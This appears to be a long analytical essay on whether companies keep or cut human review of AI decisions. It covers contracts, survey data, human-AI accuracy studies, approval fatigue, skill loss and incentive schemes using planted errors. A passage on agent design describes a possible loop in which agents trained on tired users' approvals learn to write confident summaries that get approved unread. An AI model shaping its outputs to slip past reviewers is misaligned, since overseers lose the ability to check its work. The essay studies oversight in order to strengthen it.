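Business customers, unlike shoppers, can write human review into their contracts. An insurer buying claims handling could specify which cases a person must check and how long each check should take, and could reserve the right to inspect the logs. Most such contracts are private, so it is hard to know how common these terms are. A promise of "human review" would give the insurer little protection on its own, because the vendor could meet it with nominal review. A better contract would set the share of errors that reviewers must catch, and the insurer could test this by slipping cases with known errors into the work and counting how many they caught.

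Even a well-drafted clause is expensive to enforce in court. Klein and Leffler cite research by Macaulay from 1963, which found that businesses rarely relied on formal contracts and legal threats, and mainly kept each other honest by threatening to take their business elsewhere. If that is still true, the main use of a review clause is to show the buyer what the seller is doing, so that the buyer knows when to leave.

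The clause will also protect the buyer before anyone else. An insurer wants its contractor to catch claims that the AI wrongly pays. It has much less reason to insist on review of claims that the AI wrongly refuses, because each of those saves it money until somebody complains. So business buyers could push hard for assurance while the decisions that hurt outsiders get little review.

A seller can guarantee its results instead of promising to review them. Catalini and colleagues, whose model explains why companies skip checks, also expect buyers to pay extra for guaranteed results. They predict that sellers of AI agents will compete on the "indemnified outcome", meaning that the seller pays if the work is wrong. The winners would have enough capital to cover failures and good enough checks to keep them rare. Such a guarantee works even if the customer can't observe the review, because the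 company that decides how much to check bears the loss. But guarantees are rarely complete. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine that should last ten years but has a one-year guarantee. A contract clause that fails in year five would be a similar problem.

Evidence that buyers will pay for reliability comes mostly from companies that sell it. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of 2,527 decision-makers at large companies in ten countries. Asked what mattered when choosing a provider of customer communications, 29% put reliability first, while price came eighth out of nine factors. Sinch is such a provider, and people often call price unimportant until they see the bill. The question also didn't mention human review. (McKinsey has found that the companies gaining most from AI are likelier to have rules for human checks, though they can also better afford them.)

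### Companies that withdrew AI services

The most striking figure in favour of this view comes from the same survey, in which 74% of companies that had put AI agents in front of customers said they had at some point shut one down or rolled it back because of a governance failure. *Production is where the real story starts* (Sinch, 2026) reports that about 31% of respondents blamed leaked personal data, 21% false answers or risk to the brand, and 17% the lack of a record of what had gone wrong. The share that had shut down or rolled back an agent was higher, at 81%, among companies that called their safeguards fully mature. Sinch explains that better monitoring reveals more failures. If so, many of the companies that reported no rollback may have had failures they didn't notice.

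Companies seem to care what customers think of these failures. Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* (2026) reports that 34% of respondents named damage to reputation and trust as the biggest effect of a failed AI interaction, while 35% named extra work for support staff and only 9% named lost revenue. So managers worry about the penalty that reputation models rely on, but few of them see it as an immediate loss of sales.

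The 74% figure is weaker evidence about human review. The survey asked whether companies had "ever" rolled back an agent, so a company that paused a chatbot for a weekend counts the same as one that scrapped it. It didn't ask whether a person checks the answers now. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, which notes that Sinch commissioned the survey, reports that 98% of respondents were increasing their investment in AI. 84% said their engineers spent at least half their time on safeguards, mostly software such as filters for personal data. Markets may well be pushing companies towards more oversight, but much of it could be automated.

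*RealHarm* (2025) offers some support from outside the industry's own surveys. It collects published failures of applications built on language models, and finds that almost 90% of them damaged the deployer's reputation. In about a fifth of those, the consequences were severe, and the company often took the system offline. The collection includes only failures that became public, so it can't show how often customers miss one. But it suggests that most companies avoid severe consequences even when a failure becomes public.

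Some companies withdraw AI for reasons other than its errors. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), an analyst at the research company Gartner attributes failed pilots to unclear value and rising costs as well as weak risk controls. A company that drops a chatbot because it saves too little money hasn't learned anything about human review.

Some companies are also keeping or rehiring customer service staff. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations planning large cuts to these teams would abandon those plans, and in its poll of 163 service leaders, 95% planned to keep human agents. Gartner (2026) then predicted that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027, often under new job titles. Gartner sells advice to customer service managers, the group these forecasts concern. Its survey of 321 leaders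 in October 2025 also found that only 20% had cut agents because of AI, so even if the rehiring forecast is right, it would apply to a minority of companies.

Rehired staff don't necessarily review anything. An employee who takes the calls a chatbot can't handle doesn't see the ones it handled badly unless the customer rings back. *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), a survey by the consultancy Roland Berger, finds that companies are shifting towards tools that suggest answers to a human agent. This change is more relevant because the agent can read each answer before the customer does, though how carefully they read it depends partly on how many calls are waiting.

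## The view that much human review is worth cutting

Some people think a lot of human review catches too few errors to be worth paying for, or soon will, because AI systems are making fewer errors and people are bad at spotting the rest. If so, a company that cuts review to keep up with its rivals may be doing the right thing, even if it only wants to save money.

### When errors become rare

In the claims example, with errors at 2%, review costs $4 per case and saves $9.60, counting everyone's losses. Now suppose a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, while reviewers still catch 60% of errors and each missed error still costs $800 in total:

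0.5% × 60% × $800 = $2.40

Review no longer saves as much as it costs, even for society as a whole. Over 100,000 cases, the company would spend $400,000, or $4 per case, to prevent $240,000 of losses. The company's own share of those losses is 60 cents per case, so it wants to stop reviewing, and in this case stopping is also better for society. It could pay the people harmed by the 300 extra errors their full $180,000 and still be $160,000 better off, though nothing in the example requires it to pay them.

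Review is also not worth its cost to society if the reviewer catches too few errors. When the AI's error rate is 2%, the reviewer has to catch at least a quarter of the errors to justify that cost.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, which the simple rule leaves out. This matters more as the AI improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to fix but can still wrongly change correct decisions, which are now more numerous. When the AI makes errors in 0.5% of cases, the reviewer fixes 0.3% of all cases. If the same reviewer wrongly changes one correct decision in 200, that adds errors to about 0.5% of cases, so the company pays $4 per case and ends up with more errors than it would have without review.

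### Whether people improve on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares them using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

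| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

One of the experiments gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

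In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does. But results varied widely, and researchers chose the tasks, so the average is weak evidence about any particular company. The comparison is also demanding, because a company may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI would do better alone. If the staff would do better, these results are a reason to keep the staff.

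The experiments also predate today's models. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Peer review is slow, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced. Still, the problem seems to persist with newer AI. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other differences between the experiments.

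In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models), 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 did better than doctors using conventional resources, but worse than leading models alone. They left out many of the AI's good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. The doctors clearly knew things that the AI missed, so the result is a better argument for changing how they used it than for removing them.

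Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 skin doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. They ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases the AI got wrong, a detection rate of about 34%, and with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right, so as reviewers they would have added about twice as many errors as they removed.

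Doctors who started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 where no source did. So a company that tells its reviewers to "check the citation" may get less protection than it expects. However, the trial's questions came from public exam-style collections, which the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about newer case reports, the system scored only 62% with a Llama 4 model, the same family as in the trial. Those questions are harder to compare, but a doctor could well have more to add there.

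AI can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers with the assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it. Such a tool lowers the cost of review and raises the detection rate, so under the decision rule, some review that looks wasteful today could become worth keeping.

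*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models when to remove the person from a decision. People in the model treat the AI's answer as an independent second opinion, even when it rests on the same information as their own. If that overlap is large, the AI does best alone as soon as it is better than the person, but if the overlap is moderate, it has to be better by some margin. This suggests that, as AI improves, a nurse who has spoken to the patient is worth keeping for longer than a clerk who reads the same file as the AI.

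### Required review and false assurance

Bad review can do harm as well as cost money. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policy documents and argues that most people can't provide the protection these policies expect. He cites research in which people rejected good algorithmic advice, followed bad advice, and sometimes trusted wrong answers more when given explanations. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

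Green also argues that requiring a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, so long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He replies that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

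A human reviewer can take the blame for other people's choices. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A company could similarly blame a claims handler after giving them 20 seconds per case and a target for how many to approve. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the common online claim that putting a human "in the loop" automatically ensures oversight.

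Green's argument gives less support to cutting review than it first appears to. He wants agencies to improve or stop using any algorithm that is too flawed to trust without frequent corrections. An insurer that fired its reviewers and kept the bad algorithm would be doing neither. His evidence also mostly concerns governments and older prediction tools, and some of it supports human review. In an evaluation he cites of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

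### Substitutes for a reviewer

A company that cuts review can spend some of the saving on other ways to prevent errors or limit the harm they do. It may have little choice but to cut review of AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a person can't approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. It proposes keeping individual approval for actions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

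Automated evaluation lowers the error rate. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends building a set of realistic test cases and running it whenever the model, its instructions or its data change. Simple checks come first, such as whether the output has the right format, and another AI can judge meaning where those aren't enough. Tests of an agent should cover its steps as well as its result, since an agent can reach a right answer by a method that will fail next time. In the claims example, a test programme that costs $50,000 a year adds 50 cents per case. With errors at 2%, it pays for itself if it prevents 63 of the 2,000 errors.

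A second AI can also check individual cases. Wu and colleagues found that this improved medical advice when a strong model did the final check, though some combinations didn't help. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one provider's models reviewed their own work.

Sampling costs little, but small samples can't settle whether to cut review. Suppose the claims company checks 1,000 cases perfectly and finds five errors. The true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%, and review is worth its cost to society once the rate reaches about 0.8%. The company would need to check several thousand cases to be reasonably sure whether its rate is above or below that threshold.

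Companies can instead reduce the loss from each error by limiting what the AI can access and making its actions reversible. An insurer could let its AI agent propose a payment but hold the money for two days, or let it change an address but never cancel a policy. With errors at 2%, review stops being worth its cost to society once the average total loss per error falls below $333. But a mistake can be reversed only if somebody notices it. The insurer will probably notice a payment of $50,000 instead of $5,000, while a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused may just give up.

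Companies can also let the AI decide a large volume of cases by itself, instead of having it advise a person on each one. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studied this arrangement in content moderation. Another option is to ask a person about only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tried this for scoring scientific papers, where using the AI alone was far from sufficient. Asking about two or three aspects chosen at random, rather than the right ones, increased the average error by 0.08 to 0.17 points. An insurer might similarly ask a person only whether the damage in the photos matches the claimant's story.

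### Measuring whether review works

The READY framework from Chatrath and colleagues is a way to test a review policy before relying on it. The company defines what counts as a successful case, sets a reliability target and runs the AI on cases with known answers. It uses half of those cases to choose a rule for when to send a case to a person, picking the cheapest rule that meets the target. It then tests that rule, unchanged, on the other half. The rule qualifies only if a cautious, low estimate of its reliability still meets the target.

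The second half matters because a rule that barely meets the target on the first half may have done so by chance. In the test on patient records, 46% of rules qualified when the researchers chose them without a safety margin, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points above the target. One system, GLM-5.2, seemed to need human review for just 10.9% of cases. It scored 76.2% on the second half, above the 76% target, but failed because the cautious estimate was 72.5%.

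READY also calculates how accurate the reviewers have to be. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases sent to them right. For one system, the policy would still have qualified if reviewers got 67.7% right, but for another they needed 89%, which leaves almost no room for a tired or hurried reviewer. A company should measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases it sends them rather than use their usual accuracy, because those cases are likely to be harder than average.

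To find out whether reviewers add anything, the company also needs to compare its results with and without them. It could mix several hundred cases with known answers into the reviewers' work and record what they change. Counting only the errors they catch would overstate their value, so the company should also count the correct AI decisions they changed to wrong ones. If review barely improves on the AI alone, the company could give reviewers more time or better information and repeat the test before deciding whether to cut them.

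### What a low error rate can hide

An error rate counts a $50 mistake and a $2 million mistake equally. Suppose errors in the claims example have fallen to 0.5%, but one error in a thousand costs $2 million. The average loss per error rises from $800 to about $2,800, and review saves $8.40 per case, more than twice its cost. Without review, the company's 500 errors a year would include a $2 million error about once every two years. A random sample of 1,000 cases has only about a 0.5% chance of including such an error. Wu and colleagues likewise argue that checking samples by hand can't reliably find rare but severe failures in medicine.

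Sending high-stakes cases to a person helps if the company can tell which cases those are. It can easily see the size of a payment, but it may not recognize that a missing blood test is important. Wu and colleagues found that AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and that over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reviewer who reads only the AI's plan could miss. But doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so slow or scarce human care isn't a safe alternative. READY lets a company set an optional, separate limit on severe losses, but the company still has to know how large those losses could be.

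Automated checks may also miss the same errors. If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same 20%, the second check adds nothing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. This doesn't show that AI reviewers miss the same errors, but it suggests that three of them provide fewer than three independent opinions.

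People and AI seem to notice different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at the AAAI conference in which 49.4% of the reviewers and organisers surveyed agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to find. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared how well human and AI review scores predicted which papers another conference accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, human scores reached 0.82, AI scores 0.71 and all scores together 0.88. These figures partly measure the reviews' influence, because the conference used reviews to make its decisions. Even so, a company that replaces its last human reviewer with a third AI check could miss more problems than it would expect from each check's error rate.

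A measured error rate can also stop being accurate. Badagi and colleagues warn that a supplier's update can change how a system behaves without any visible failure. Fagan thinks that directors who no longer have people double-check the AI might only need to confirm that the software is up to date, but that would not reveal such a change. An update that raised the error rate from 0.5% to 2% would make review worth its cost again, and a company that had let its reviewers go might take months to replace them.

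The company also has a financial interest in finding a low error rate. It can choose easy test cases, define errors narrowly or count only complaints. Even an honest company can underestimate the rate if its usual reviewers measure it. If they catch 60% of errors, they will measure a true rate of 1% as 0.6%. At 1%, review saves society $4.80 per case and should continue, but at 0.6% it would save only $2.88 and the company would have a reasonable case for cutting it. Chatrath and colleagues want someone independent to check that evaluations others contribute to READY use cases that represent the real work and score them soundly. A company testing its own review has no independent check unless it hires someone to do one or a customer insists.

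## The view that review wears away inside companies even without rivals

A company can choose a sensible amount of review, hire enough people to do it and still have much less of it two years later. The reviewers get used to the AI being right, tire of approving things, fall behind and forget how to do the work themselves. Nobody decides to cut anything, so the company's rules and budget look the same as before. Under the decision rule, the company might have planned for a detection rate of 60%, but the rate fell while nobody was measuring it. People who hold this view think the decline can start without competition, though competition may speed it up.

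### Bias, fatigue and volume

Automation bias can appear within a single sitting. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

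| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got over half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a real product used in a hospital. But the suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, which should, if anything, have made the radiologists more careful.

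Training people about AI doesn't seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, in which doctors could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. According to Patel in the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors with error-free suggestions. Some of that gap comes from the loss of good advice on three cases, so it overstates how much the bad advice misled doctors.

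A trial with real patients found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't, and found them nearly indistinguishable. But these doctors could question and examine the patient themselves. A claims reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a file has much less information to check it against.

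Approval fatigue occurs when people answer so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

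Anthropic was making the case for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where their own code was not at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. But real users behave similarly. They approve 97% of permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly right, but people evidently can say no when the question seems worth their attention. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when rushed.

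Users sometimes get more approval requests from AI agents than they can read. At 30 seconds each, 300 requests would take a user two and a half hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files, and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the agent had been running with automatic approval, which some users choose because the alternative is answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

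A company could ask its staff to watch the agent and step in only when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that this relies on staff vigilance, which also decays, and on some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who can't do the work will struggle to see when the AI has done it badly. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy in Poland, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, and found that their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before they had worked with it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that other researchers dispute whether AI caused the fall. In software, Singh, Ghosh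 and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite research in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new library gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

Singh and colleagues model a firm that keeps workers as a fallback for when its AI fails. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, builds on their model to work out how much practice keeps the workers' skill steady. People learn when they are working on a case and the AI fails, and they forget when they leave cases to the AI. Skill holds steady when the two balance:

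learning rate × AI failure rate × share worked by people = forgetting rate × share left to the AI

The two shares add up to one, so the share that people must work on themselves is

forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

For radiology, Bauer uses a learning rate of 0.40, a forgetting rate of 0.45 and an AI that fails 10% of the time. With these values, radiologists would need to read 92% of scans without leaning on the AI to keep up their skill. If the AI failed only 1% of the time, the share would be 99%, because people with fewer failures to learn from need more practice to stay equally good. Even at 92%, a hospital would get little of the speed it had paid for.

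Bauer's inputs are rough, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. If people learn half as much from checking a correct answer as from dealing with a wrong one, the share for radiology drops to 67%. The share still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn equally from both.

A firm may not want to keep its staff's skill steady. Singh and colleagues point out that when AI is more reliable, the firm falls back on people less often and has less reason to pay for their practice. So the firm may cut back on practice just as its staff need more of it.

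### How the design of agents wears reviewers down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems reinforce each other and that the usual design of agents makes them worse, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People using an agent have to supervise it while trying to finish a task of their own. To supervise it well, they would have to follow its plan, the tools it picks and a stream of intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can read. When the agent stops to ask for approval, they have to switch from skimming to careful thought in the middle of a task, which people do badly. As they rely on the agent more, they also get less practice in the judgement that approval requires.

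Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If a tired user approves a short, confident summary without checking it, training on that approval teaches the agent to write more such summaries, which are even easier to approve unread. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and haven't measured it.

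Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers could group related actions so that people can judge them together, or have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Deployers can schedule breaks, rotate staff between work with and without AI, and drop targets that reward volume. They can also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Planted errors and breaks work even when reviewers don't notice that their attention has slipped. However, tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the AI is workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the data for performance reviews.

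Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is already running. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to form good habits. Their reasoning is plausible, but it is more an argument than a finding. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. Companies can also draw the opposite conclusion from the same fatigue, as Anthropic did when it made the automated check the default.

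### Paying people to look for rare errors

A company could try to buy attention. Say that checking a case properly costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and raises the chance of catching an error by 0.5, compared with waving the case through. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each error caught will check only if

error rate × added detection × bonus ≥ cost of the effort

The bonus must be at least $40 when the AI gets 5% of cases wrong, and at least $2,000 when it gets 0.1% wrong.

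The larger bonus is also rarer, so the company pays about $1 per case on average either way. But at 0.1%, a reviewer who carefully checks 100 cases a day would earn one bonus every 20 working days, and many people would prefer an easier day. The company also has to know which errors the reviewer caught.

Review costs the company much more if it can see only whether the final answer was right, and pays for right answers. The same condition applies, so each right answer must earn the reviewer $40 or $2,000, but the reviewer now collects that money on nearly every case because the AI is nearly always right without help. At 0.1% errors, the company would pay about $2,000 per case to get $1 worth of effort. Even if each missed error cost the company $100,000, checking would be worth only $50 per case, so the company still couldn't afford to pay for it this way.

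In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which better AI makes human oversight harder. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may rationally delay adopting better AI, drop review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. The argument doesn't depend on competition, so it would also apply to a monopolist or a tax office.

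*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. This applies to pay per answer, spot checks and bonuses for a good average. When pay is a fixed amount per right answer, the paper's minimum payment rises 50-fold as errors fall from 5% to 0.1%. For accuracy-based pay in general, its minimum rises only about 2.3-fold for a worker who isn't averse to risk, so a better-designed scheme might be a lot cheaper.

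The models leave out some things that matter in practice. Yin and colleagues don't allow negative pay, so the company can't fine a reviewer for a missed error, though few employees could pay a $2,000 fine anyway. Their model also assumes reviewers care only about money and effort, whereas many nurses and engineers would check because they don't want anyone to get hurt. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, which fits the experiments on fatigue. But a conscientious reviewer should still need a smaller bonus than the model implies.

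The solution that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, the condition becomes

2% × 0.5 × bonus ≥ $1

so a bonus of $100 is enough. The company pays about $1 per case on average, plus the cost of preparing the errors, however good the AI gets. Reviewers mustn't be able to spot the planted cases without checking them, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI really made in the past. The company also has to make sure that no planted error takes effect. Their experiments calculate how reviewers would respond from the model's own assumptions, so how well this works on tired people is still a guess.

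Another remedy is to make errors easier to predict. Bastani and Cachon's research supports using AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others. If an insurer knew that nearly all its AI's mistakes were in flood claims, its reviewers could concentrate on those and find errors often enough to stay interested.

In the models discussed so far, reviewers know how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who overrate the AI. These workers cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI makes the combined result worse. Telling them the true error rate would help. But if workers underrate the AI, correcting them can reduce the firm's profit, because the firm benefited from their extra care.

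### Evidence from settings without competitors

If review decays because of causes inside organisations, it should also decay in monopolies, public agencies and volunteer projects. The experiments on radiologists and software testers show that people can miss most errors even without competition, but not how much review decays over months of ordinary work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code changes written by AI agents for open-source projects over seven months in 2025. The share of changes approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but Yu and colleagues think this reflects a longer queue rather than more careful reading.

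Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because they noticed it improving, since the agents received updates during the study. Some of the evidence counts against this. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all with the date once the analysis accounted for that experience. The changes weren't getting smaller either. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality and can't rule out the explanation. The reviewers also approved well under half of what they saw, so they weren't close to rubber-stamping.

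Open source projects aren't entirely free of competition either. They usually don't charge for their code, but companies pay many of the people who maintain the popular ones, and those people have deadlines.

Public bodies offer a cleaner comparison, but the cases are mixed. Ofqual, the British exams regulator, had no competitors, yet outside review of its grading algorithm was nominal from the start, so it didn't wear away. By contrast, the child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's errors.

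A better test would be to plant the same errors every few months in the AI output that reviewers check at public agencies and at companies that do similar work. If this view is right, detection rates should fall in both as reviewers gain experience with the AI, and rotating staff should raise them again. If competition is the main cause, the rates should fall mostly in the companies, and mostly after a new rival arrives or prices drop.

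### How competition could speed up the decay

The two explanations can both be true. Fatigue depends on how many cases each reviewer handles, and competition can raise that number through staff cuts and quotas. A reviewer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If a price war leads the company to halve the team, the remaining reviewers have one minute for each case and reach their fiftieth after 50 minutes instead of 100.

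In the claims example, halving the review team would cut the cost of review from $4 to $2 per case. Suppose the detection rate then fell from 60% to 20%. The company would bear another $1.60 of losses per case, so it would be 40 cents better off, while total losses, including other people's, would rise by $6.40. The company would still record every case as reviewed by a person.

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by a technology executive, points out that challenging the AI takes extra work while accepting its recommendation doesn't. A reviewer who has to explain every disagreement and also meet a quota of 240 cases will probably disagree less. A monopolist can set the same quota but has more room to relax it once planted errors reveal a problem.

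Competition for staff can raise or lower how much firms invest in their workers' skills. Singh and colleagues compare a single firm with two identical firms that can't outbid each other on pay, so workers choose between them by the skills each job builds. If those skills have little influence on workers' choices, the firms invest less in skill than a single firm would, because a trained worker can take the skill to the other firm. If workers respond strongly, a firm may offer more practice to attract them. But the firm has most reason to offer that practice to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, so the weakest reviewers could still get the least.

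## What happened to safety in other industries when competition grew

If competition drives out careful companies, then companies that suddenly have to compete for customers should cut spending on safety to match cheaper rivals, and accidents should rise. If markets reward careful companies, accidents should hold steady or fall, because customers can now leave a company that worries them. The United States came close to testing these predictions when it freed airlines from control of their fares and routes in 1978, and trucking and freight railways from similar controls in 1980. It did much the same for about half of its nuclear reactors around 2000. In each case the government loosened its control of prices but kept regulating safety.

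*Deregulation and Safety* (Savage, 2003) explains why people feared that deregulation would make transport less safe. Some new airlines and hauliers might openly offer less safety at a lower price. Others might pose as safe companies, charge the usual price for a while and leave the market before customers found out. Inexperienced companies might spend too little on safety by mistake, because they pay for training and equipment now but for crashes years later. Older companies close to bankruptcy might cut safety spending because they had little left to lose.

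### Airlines after 1978

Airline accident rates kept falling after deregulation. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) found that the large jet airlines had 36% fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than the same group had in 1970–78. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) extended the 1955–77 trend forward and found that later accident rates stayed close to it, though they were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990. Savage did the same for fatal accidents up to 2002 and found that they deviated from the old trend only around 1989 and 1990. A trend can't show what would have happened under the old rules, but a large decline in safety should have been visible.

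Rose cites research by Oster and Zorn which found that accidents per million departures at the established airlines fell by 54% between the regulated years and 1979–85. The rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure, which should have risen if airlines had skimped on maintenance, fell by 71%. She also cites Kennet, who followed 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation the airlines left longer gaps between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the old checking was probably not worth its cost, which is what people who want to cut human review of AI say about much of that review.

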